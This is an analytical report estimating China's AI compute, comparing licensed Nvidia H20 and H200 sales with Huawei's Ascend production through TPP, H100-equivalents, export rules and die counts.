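# Estimating Chinese AI compute: licensed Nvidia chips compared with Huawei's production

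## The chips, the units and the basic calculation

AI models run on specialised processors called AI chips, and the supply of these chips limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it. Two companies matter most for China's supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most of the world's AI developers use, and it has sold some of them to China when the US government allowed it. Huawei, a Chinese company, designs its own line, called Ascend. Several research groups have tried to estimate how much AI compute, meaning the total processing power of a set of chips, each company adds to China's supply. These estimates matter for US policy because Nvidia's chips give Chinese developers compute they would otherwise lack, unless Huawei can meet Chinese demand alone, in which case export limits mostly reduce Nvidia's sales.

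The United States began restricting these exports in October 2022, when it barred sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020 (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Council on Foreign Relations). Nvidia later designed the H20, a much slower chip that stayed within the limits. In 2025 the US government first required a licence for the H20, then approved limited sales. On December 8, 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, a full-strength chip, with a 25% surcharge (TechInsights, *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China*, 2025). By early December 2026 Nvidia had said that it was no longer shipping China any licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes both the H20 and the H200.

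### What an AI chip consists of

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device that a customer buys, as the research institute Epoch AI notes in its study of Huawei's production. Huawei's current AI chips each hold two logic dies, so a million good dies make at most half a million finished chips.

The logic die does the calculating, which in an AI model is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. It holds many small circuits that do these multiplications in parallel. Manufacturers cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so a designer who wants more silicon has to put several dies in one device. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022 and the usual yardstick in this field, uses one die of 814 square millimetres, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The H200 uses the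 same die. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, at two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 at two of about 400. The 950 therefore has about as much logic silicon as an H100 but is roughly half as fast. The manufacturing process is presumably part of the reason. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's dies on a 4-nanometre process, while Huawei depends for the 950 mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer whose best process in mass production is of the 7-nanometre class.

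Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The manufacturer stacks memory dies and places the stack beside the logic die, so that data travels only a short way over thousands of fine wires. Both sit on an interposer, a base, usually of silicon, that carries this wiring. The whole assembly is called the package. The H100 has five HBM stacks and the H200 has six of a newer type, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely by Huawei engineers, reports eight stacks on the 910C. A shortage of logic dies or memory, or a high failure rate in assembly, can limit the number of finished chips.

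The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic but different memory. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), the speech that announced them, Huawei's Eric Xu said both use Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the cheaper version, the 950PR, because its memory bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, which is ordinary and much more plentiful. If that is right, HBM supply limits production of the 950DT, the version with faster memory, but has little effect on production of the 950PR.

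### Number of chips times performance

Analysts estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. McGuire calls the result the best single metric of a country's AI hardware production. Analysts add chips up because large AI jobs run on thousands of them at once, so a buyer can at least partly make up for slow chips by using more of them. Huawei openly pursues this strategy. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72 chips.

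Multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each gives a theoretical maximum, because it assumes that no performance is lost when chips work together. In practice, chips wait for data from one another, and weak software leaves circuits idle. The figure is useful mainly because analysts can calculate it the same way for every chip.

Performance here means calculations per second, and one TFLOPS is a trillion calculations per second on numbers with a fractional part. A chip runs faster but less precisely when it uses fewer bits to store each number. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8, and every chip below that supports both formats is twice as fast in FP8.

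| Chip | Peak dense performance (TFLOPS) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 (FP8) | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (FP8) | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 (FP8) | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | about 750–780 (FP16) | about 12,000–12,500 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.76–0.79 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (FP8) | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 0.51 |
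| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (FP8) | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 0.51 |

The H100 and H200 rows use Nvidia's specification pages for the versions in its standard eight-chip servers. The performance figures are halved, for a reason explained below. The H20's datasheet values come from Liu (2026), *Think Before You Grid-Search*, a paper on tuning AI servers, which also reports that a cluster of 16 H20s reached 89% of the stated FP8 peak and 81% of the stated bandwidth. The 950's speed and the 950DT's memory figures come from Xu's speech. The memory figures for the 910C and 950PR come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and Epoch AI's figures agree with them. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs of 2026 to carry 96 GB instead of 144 GB, at the same bandwidth.

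### From TPP to H100-equivalents

The US export rules measure a chip's performance by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its dense operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits and 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits, which are the same apart from rounding. The press often describes TPP as the number of calculations per second, but this leaves out the bit length, which lets one figure cover chips that use different formats.

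*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, an October 2023 rule in the Federal Register, simplified the control entry for AI chips, and the entry's technical notes explain how to calculate total processing performance (TPP). According to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the regulations also require a company applying for a licence to export AI chips to add up the TPP of every chip in the application. This is the same calculation analysts make when they multiply the number of chips by the performance of each.

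An H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI calculates a chip's value in H100-equivalents by dividing its dense FP8 rate by the H100's, which is 1,979. The H20 is therefore worth 296 ÷ 1,979, or 0.15. The H200 is worth exactly 1, because it improves on the H100 only in memory. Both versions of the 950 are worth 1,000 ÷ 1,979, a little over 0.5.

The 910C takes more work, since it has no native FP8 and Huawei's speech does not give its speed directly. Epoch AI divides its FP16 rate by the H100's 989. Two routes to that rate start from Huawei's own statements:

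- Xu's speech credits a system of 384 chips with up to 300 PFLOPS (300,000 TFLOPS). That is 781 TFLOPS per chip. The speech does not name the number format, but only FP16 fits the other evidence. The factor is 781 ÷ 989, or 0.79.
- Zuo and colleagues report that one chip processed 6,688 tokens (word fragments) of input per second, which they state as 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOPS. Dividing the one by the other gives about 1,503 TFLOPS. They ran the model in INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, so the right divisor is the H100's 8-bit rate, and the factor is 1,503 ÷ 1,979, or 0.76. Their figures for output tokens lead to nearly the same speed, 1,506.

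Cao reports in *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei* that Bernstein analysts give the 910C a TPP of 12,800, which would make the factor 0.81. The TPP figure corresponds to exactly 800 TFLOPS at 16 bits and looks rounded, so the range of 0.76 to 0.79 seems better.

The disagreement over the 910C's rating has little effect on total compute. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's production in 2026 is 1.5 million chips: 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the 910C. The 1.07 million chips of the 950 series come to about 541,000 H100-equivalents. At 0.79 H100-equivalents each, the 910Cs add about 340,000, which brings the total to Epoch AI's published figure of 880,000. Using 0.76 for the 910C would lower the total by 13,000, or 1.5%, a much smaller difference than the uncertainty over whether Huawei makes 1.5 million chips.

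The gap between the paper figure and the performance users get is larger. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, although its TPP is roughly 80% of the H100's. But Zuo and colleagues report more tokens per TFLOPS than published results for the H100, using a DeepSeek model that Huawei's engineers had tuned for their own system. Both findings can be true, because a skilled team serving one model can get close to the hardware's limit, while a developer whose software was written for Nvidia's chips probably will not. No single correction factor would cover both cases, so it is reasonable to keep the paper figure as the common unit and to treat 0.76 to 0.79 as likely to overstate Huawei's performance in much ordinary use.

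The unit also doesn't account for memory bandwidth, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. By bandwidth, the H20 equals 1.2 H100s instead of 0.15, the 950DT also equals 1.2, the 910C equals 0.96 and the 950PR equals 0.48. Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed but did not reduce its memory. Liu calculates that the H20 can do about 74 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about 590 for an H100.

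### Sparsity and number formats

Nvidia's site lists the H200 at 3,958 TFLOPS at FP8, twice the figure in the table, because the larger number assumes sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip half of the multiplications when a model's numbers contain zeros in a set pattern, two in every group of four. Ordinary models do not have that pattern, so the dense rate, without skipping, is the one to expect. AMAX's *HPC Datasheet NVIDIA H200* (2024), a partner company's copy of Nvidia's sheet, labels the figure "With sparsity" in a footnote, and Nvidia's H100 datasheet adds that the specifications are half as high without it.

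TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis firm, appears to have mixed sparse and dense figures when it reported that the H200 delivers 13 times the compute of the H20. It compared 3,958 TFLOPS for the H200, which includes sparsity, with 296 for the H20, which does not. The dense figures give a ratio of 1,979 ÷ 296, or 6.7, which is consistent with McGuire's "over six times". IFP's summary gives "almost 6x", although the figures in its own appendix also give 6.7. The same sparsity error in an estimate of Chinese compute would count every H200 as two H100-equivalents, doubling the compute that a licence appears to add.

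The figure 1,979 is easy to misread because it has two meanings in these sources. It is the dense 8-bit rate in Epoch AI's formula and the 16-bit rate with sparsity on Nvidia's specification pages.

Comparisons between chips also depend on the number format, and there may be no single right one to use. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate in FP4, which uses only 4 bits per number, but the earlier Hopper generation cannot. IFP lists a server with eight B300s, the top Blackwell chip, at 36 PFLOPS in FP8 and 108 in FP4, or 4,500 and 13,500 TFLOPS per chip. The B300 is therefore 2.3 times as fast as an H200 if both use FP8, and 6.8 times as fast if the B300 uses FP4 and the H200 uses FP8. By TPP, the ratio is 3.4. The format also affects national comparisons. IFP's estimate of the American lead over China in compute produced in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling, ranges from 21 to 49 times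 depending on the format.

Writing in December 2025, IFP argues for FP8 as the main basis for comparing chips. Industry experts had told it that no AI company was yet using Blackwell's extra FP4 speed to train models. Hopper chips can also store a model in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which reduces memory traffic but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. The case for FP8 weakens as developers learn to use FP4.

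The same question arises inside China, but IFP's report overlooks it, describing Huawei's chips as unable to calculate in 4 bits. That is true of the 910C, but the 950 series reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP4, according to Xu's speech. At that rate, a 950 matches an H200 running in FP8. Counting the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate this way would raise Huawei's 2026 total from 880,000 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a far larger change than any dispute over the 910C would make. This count would be generous to Huawei, because IFP found that hardly anyone makes full use of FP4.

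The number format has the opposite effect for the 910C. INT8 works well for running a model, because Zuo and colleagues found accuracy comparable to the original across 16 benchmarks. Training is more sensitive to precision. A developer who trains in FP8 on an H200 but has to use FP16 on a 910C gets 750 to 780 TFLOPS instead of 1,979, a factor below 0.4. Most published models still used 16-bit training when IFP wrote, and the higher factor applies to them.

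### Yearly supply, installed stock and the status of a chip

A total in H100-equivalents also needs a date and a label showing whether it counts yearly supply or installed stock. Yearly supply is the number of chips delivered or produced within a year. Installed stock is all the chips working and in service at a given moment, including those from earlier years. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 for Huawei is yearly supply, so comparing it with all the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have ever bought would make Huawei look weaker than it is.

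IFP's estimate of the world's stock of Hopper chips at the end of 2025 shows how analysts add up chips year by year. It counts 900,000 H100s and H800s (an earlier version for China) up to 2023, 2.5 million H100s and H200s in 2024 and 160,000 in 2025, for a total of 3.56 million. It then adds 1.46 million H20s, 460,000 of which it infers by dividing Nvidia's H20 revenue in 2025 by a price of $11,500. The H20s make up 29% of these chips but only 6% of their processing power, about 218,000 H100-equivalents, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. The estimate takes most of its figures from production and counts every chip made as installed. This probably causes little error for American data centres, which are short of chips, but it could cause a large one for China.

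A chip counts as planned when a company has announced it or an analyst has forecast it. It counts as licensed when the US government has authorised the sale, as shipped when it has left for the customer, and as installed when it runs in a data centre. Huawei's chips need no American licence. Estimates can include chips that are still only planned, such as Huawei's 950DT. In September 2025, Xu promised it for the last quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* reports that in June 2026 a Huawei vice president was still announcing it for later that year. Epoch AI's estimate includes 320,000 950DTs, which make up 18% of Huawei's compute for 2026.

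Licensed Nvidia chips can be held up at more points than Huawei's. IFP reports that Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 in 2025, after Washington said it would approve sales. A licence for 100,000 H200s authorises 100,000 H100-equivalents, but China's installed stock does not grow until Nvidia ships the chips, Chinese customs lets them in and the buyer installs them in servers. Chips that sit in a Chinese warehouse count towards yearly supply but add nothing to the compute developers can use.

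## What Nvidia was allowed to sell and what reached China

### The H20 in 2024 and 2025

Analysts usually estimate that Nvidia sold about one million H20s in 2024, before the licence requirement began in April 2025. Nvidia does not publish unit sales. IFP's total of 1.46 million H20s, less the 460,000 it assigns to 2025, also gives one million. At IFP's price of $11,500 per chip, a million H20s would have brought in about $11.5 billion.

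The evidence for 2025 is better, because Nvidia reported its H20 revenue separately. It sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to April, before the licence requirement stopped shipments. In the next quarter it sold none to customers in China, though one customer outside China bought about $650 million worth. In the quarter to October, H20 sales were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. These amounts add up to $5.3 billion, which at $11,500 per chip gives IFP's figure of 460,000 chips. IFP was counting Hopper chips worldwide, so its figure includes the $650 million sale. An estimate for China should exclude that sale, which lowers the total by about 57,000 chips to roughly 400,000.

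Over the two years, then, China received about 1.4 million H20s, worth some 210,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia can have licences to sell chips in China and still sell few of them. Washington had approved some H20 sales by the quarter in which Nvidia sold $50 million worth, but the large orders never came, and Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. At $11,500 each, $50 million pays for about 4,300 chips.

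### What the January 2026 rule permits

Until January 2026, US officials reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, while the B300 far exceeds the TPP limit, at 36,000 or more.

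The rule also caps the volume. An applicant must show that, for the product in question:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Nvidia may sell China one H200 for every two that American customers received between the chip's first commercial shipment and the date of the application. The rule's introduction states this cap in units and its binding text states it in TPP, but the two are equivalent for the H200 because every H200 has the same TPP.

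The rule sets no absolute number, and outsiders cannot calculate one because Nvidia reports its American shipments to the Bureau but not to the public. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, puts the cap at about 900,000 H200-equivalents, which would require 1.8 million to have gone to American customers. That looks too high for H200s alone, because IFP counted about 2.66 million H100s and H200s worldwide in 2024 and 2025. Introl's figure may combine several qualifying products, since the H100 and AMD's MI325X also fall below the limits. The cap is unlikely to grow much because American buyers have largely moved on to newer chips.

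To get a licence, Nvidia must stay under the cap and certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and Nvidia must give the Bureau a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places.

An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment, and the Bureau still presumes denial for chips that go to China directly from another country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a licensed chip has to enter the United States before it can leave for China. Washington collects its 25% when the chip enters. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a presidential proclamation of January 14 that put a 25% import duty on chips with similar specifications.

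### Ten approved buyers and Beijing's limits

By May 2026 the US government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites a Financial Times report that each company may buy up to 100,000 chips. That would allow up to one million chips in total, but some companies' limits may be lower, and US export licences are confidential.

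Each purchase also needs approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, and that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, preferred companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

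According to the Financial Times, Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, and regulators were directing them to Hong Kong. The two reports are compatible if the 200,000 refers to chips entering the mainland and the rest of the allowance was meant for elsewhere, though neither report states this.

### The first deliveries

Shipments began in the summer. *U.S. Officials Reportedly Confirm First NVIDIA H200 AI GPU Shipments To China* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that a US trade official told a congressional hearing in mid-July that only a very small quantity had shipped. The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to two sources cited by the Financial Times.

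Reuters reported a similar figure in November. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters report, cites one person who said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If "several" means three to six, the total is 30,000 to 60,000 chips, well under the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly considering and a small part of what the American licences appear to allow.

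In August, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre compute in China for the quarter to October 25, even though shipments were already under way, as Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in that quarter.

### The halt in November

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and, at the time, interim chief executive, gave the $2.4 billion figure on an earnings call on November 17. She said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and that its forecast for the next quarter included none. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters report, notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. After the August episode, a forecast of zero alone would be weak evidence.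 Her statement about shipments is much stronger because it describes what the company was already doing.

It is unclear why Nvidia stopped. Beijing was holding back approval for large imports, so there may have been little point in sending more. Politics in Washington had also changed. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on November 12 after reports about his personal conduct, and on November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in data centres abroad. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, who came closest to an explanation when he spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace". The reports describe a decision by Nvidia and do not mention any withdrawal of the American licences.

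Huang's return does not seem to have changed this. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that he was reinstated later in November and testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, where senators asked about chip smuggling. Nvidia had announced no new licensed shipments by then.

### $2.4 billion of sales and 600,000 stored chips

Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers about $27,000 per H200, with some variation by order. At that price, $2.4 billion in revenue would correspond to about 89,000 chips. But the early November Reuters report cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Those would be worth $16.2 billion at the same price.

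A different price does not remove the conflict:

| Price per H200 | H200s that $2.4 billion buys | Value of 600,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 600,000 | $2.4 billion |
| $20,000 | 120,000 | $12 billion |
| $27,000 | 89,000 | $16.2 billion |
| $35,000 | 69,000 | $21 billion |

The two figures match only at $4,000 a chip, about a third of what IFP assumes for the much weaker H20. Prices inside China are far above $27,000. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites an October 21 university procurement result listing two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (roughly $65,000) each. Those prices include resellers' margins, so they are a poor guide to what Nvidia earned.

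Nvidia almost certainly did not book the missing sales in an earlier quarter, since very little had shipped by mid-July and the previous quarter ended that month. The sales also could not have come in the few days between the quarter's end on October 25 and the Reuters report, because Nvidia's forecast for the new quarter would then have included them. Sales of $16.2 billion would be hard to overlook even for a company that reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October. The licensed Hopper sales were about 2% of that revenue.

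The most likely explanation is that Nvidia had not yet sold most of the chips in Hong Kong. A Financial Times report from August gives some support for this, saying that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's account of the report doesn't give their location, but the number is close enough to 600,000 that both figures may refer to much the same stock.

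One difficulty is that US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020. Nvidia would have needed licences to send the chips there, and under the January rule they would have passed through the United States, where the 25% duty applies. It seems odd to pay that duty on hundreds of thousands of chips without a firm buyer. Under the volume cap, American customers would also need to have received at least 1.2 million H200s, which is possible but would be a large share of IFP's worldwide count.

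The chips may still have committed buyers, though. A company normally records revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer. If the Chinese companies had ordered the chips on condition that Beijing allowed the imports, the chips could be in Hong Kong, intended for a named buyer, without being counted in Nvidia's revenue. This would explain both numbers, but no report describes such contracts.

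Resellers may also have brought in part of the stock, with Nvidia recording those sales under other countries. Three of Reuters' sources described small quantities shipped through intermediaries and indirect routes, but no published evidence suggests that this trade reached hundreds of thousands of chips.

Finally, the 600,000 figure could be wrong. It comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia, the Hong Kong government and the Chinese ministries did not respond to Reuters' questions. The sources may have counted chips that Nvidia had set aside for Chinese buyers but not yet moved.

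The revenue figure is the most reliable of these numbers because Nvidia is legally liable for what it tells investors. But Kress spoke of licensed Hopper products, which could include some H20s or other hardware, and Nvidia can count a sale as revenue while the chips are still in a warehouse. The licences show only what Nvidia may sell. The only evidence of where the chips are comes from anonymously sourced reports, which are most convincing where separate outlets agree, as the Financial Times and Reuters do on 10,000 chips per company.

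This suggests that companies on the mainland had received between about 20,000 and about 90,000 chips through licensed sales. The low figure counts only ByteDance and Tencent, and the high figure assumes that everything Nvidia sold had crossed the border. The number installed may be lower.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong should be counted separately. They would provide nearly three times the compute of all the H20s that China received in 2024 and 2025, but they were idle in early November, and Tom's Hardware reports that the city lacks the electricity to run them. At the H200's maximum of 700 watts per chip, they would draw 420 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. So approval from Beijing would matter more to China's usable compute in the near term than new American licences would.

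### Chips outside the licensed count

Chinese companies also buy Nvidia hardware that is weak enough to meet the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That total is more than fourteen times the licensed Hopper revenue for the quarter. The cards are still planned supply, and the Hopper figures don't include them.

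Smuggled chips are harder to count. Prices show that an unofficial market exists and that supply is short. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. An asking price does not prove a sale or indicate volume. The university purchase is slightly better evidence, because the approved buyers Reuters describes are all companies, but it involves only two cards.

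A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced Nvidia chip can rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. For years this was largely legal. Buying chips for use abroad was already restricted. In guidance dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China, even when the chips go to a third country. Chinese companies could still rent computing time in data centres they did not own.

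The rule of November 16 targets those data centres. It requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). It also extends licence requirements to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

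Inquisitr reports a 90-day delay before the rule takes effect, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) attributes a date of November 19 to the Bureau. Both could be right if some provisions start later than others, but the Bureau's date is the better one for the rule as a whole. The EconoTimes article also describes a congressional inquiry into whether US officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips, centred on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore.

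Chinese developers can train and run models on rented chips that stay outside China. These chips are not part of China's yearly supply or installed stock, but an estimate of the compute available to Chinese developers would have to include them. The licensed-sales figures can't be used to count them.

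## Huawei's output estimated from reports and logic dies

Huawei is a private company and does not publish sales figures for its Ascend chips, so estimates cannot be checked against quarterly chip revenue, as they can for Nvidia. Some estimates come from officials, customers or unnamed people close to Huawei. Others start with the number of silicon wafers at the factory and subtract the losses at each stage of production.

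### Counts for 2025

The US Commerce Department gave the lowest figure. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that China could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to Zafar in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The Wire China, a news magazine, attributes the same number to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2025 testimony.

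Other estimates are several times higher. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts output at 507,000 units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, counting 653,000 of the 2025 units as 910Cs and the rest as older 910Bs. TrendForce (2025) cites an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 of the two chips combined. The investment firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each, according to the methodology page of Epoch AI's chip sales dataset.

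*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg report republished by Gulf News, gives figures of up to 1 million dies for 2025 and about 300,000 finished 910Cs.

These figures are easier to compare in dies. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two, so SemiAnalysis's count comes to 1.46 million dies and Bernstein's to 1.05 million. Bernstein's and Bloomberg's figures therefore nearly agree, and SemiAnalysis's is about 40% higher. The number of dies also tracks compute closely, because a 910C is a little over twice as fast as a 910B. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, or 530,000 H100-equivalents. Bernstein's chip counts would give about 390,000 at the same conversion rates.

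Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's 910C figure because SemiAnalysis explains its estimate in far more detail. This is reasonable, but SemiAnalysis published in September and had to forecast the last months of 2025. Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei had told customers it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, with about 100,000 more reserved mainly for its own cloud business. The safest range for 2025 seems to be 390,000 to 530,000 H100-equivalents.

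### The dies that TSMC made

Many of the Ascend chips that Huawei finished in 2024 and 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC, even though US export rules effectively bar TSMC from supplying Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo. The two figures are consistent if a wafer cost about $10,000. Huawei would then have received 50,000 wafers with room for some 4 million dies, and 2.9 million good ones would mean a yield of 72%, which is plausible for TSMC.

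Teardowns, in which engineers open a finished chip and identify who made each part, provide physical evidence too. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that TechInsights found TSMC's dies in the 910C, next to older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown covers only a few samples, so it can't establish what share of all 910Cs used TSMC dies. But the share could have been very large, because TSMC's dies alone would have covered SemiAnalysis's counts for 2024 and 2025. Together, those counts require about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed.

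This may explain the Commerce Department's low figure. Epoch AI suggests that the 200,000 might include only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain, which could make it compatible with 800,000 finished chips. Patel and colleagues think the number is wrong. Kessler spoke of what China could produce, which is consistent with either explanation.

The word "chip" is ambiguous here too. The Wire China describes a stockpile of 2 to 3 million TSMC-made AI chips, but this is probably a count of dies. At two dies each, 2.9 million dies make at most 1.45 million 910Cs. The same article quotes the researcher Lennart Heim, who asks why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips at home. His point is strong for 2024, when SMIC was still struggling to start production, but weaker for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026, so Huawei's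 later output depends on SMIC and Huawei's own factories.

### Counts for 2026 and plans for 2027

In the same September 2025 report, Bloomberg said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and to raise Ascend output to as many as 1.6 million dies. Those dies would make about 700,000 finished chips, made up of the 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 units of a planned successor with four dies each. The die total includes dies Huawei already had in stock and relies on Huawei's own yield forecasts. Bloomberg linked the four-die chip to the 950DT, which Epoch AI describes as having two logic dies, so either the design changed or the report mixed up two products.

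The Wall Street Journal later reported, in an article Epoch AI cites, that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. At two dies each, that is 3 million dies, almost twice Bloomberg's figure. But the total die area would be only about a third larger than in Bloomberg's plan, because the 950's dies are smaller. This estimate uses Epoch AI's mix of chips and assumes that all of Bloomberg's dies were the size of the 910C's.

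Epoch AI's median for 2026 is also 1.5 million, but the two estimates are only partly independent, because half of Epoch's figure is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly aimed to make. If Huawei misses that target, both estimates are too high. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that all Chinese companies will ship a total of 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, with more than half coming from Huawei. That implies a minimum of about 1.06 million for Huawei.

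Revenue offers a rough check on the estimate of 1.5 million chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each. But at the price of around $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, the 320,000 950DTs in its estimate would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving only about $4,700 for each of the other chips. That looks too low, given that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, earned about $8,500 for each of its weaker Siyuan 590s in 2025. The revenue forecast is based on orders Huawei had already received and may leave out chips for its own cloud business. The 1.5 million estimate may also be too high.

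US officials reportedly had a much higher estimate when they approved H200 sales. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* cites a Bloomberg source who said officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) addressed this estimate in a letter to Lutnick that December. The officials may have been counting only logic dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory, but they expected an HBM shortage to keep output far below that.

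Nvidia gave the government a report while it was lobbying for permission to sell. According to The Wire China, which reviewed the document, Nvidia put Huawei's 2025 sales at 1 million chips. Nvidia also expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, with production reaching 50,000 a month. Nvidia had an incentive to portray Huawei as a strong rival, yet even its 910C figure is well below a few million. The report drew on SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and others and contained no new modelling, so it should not count as a separate estimate.

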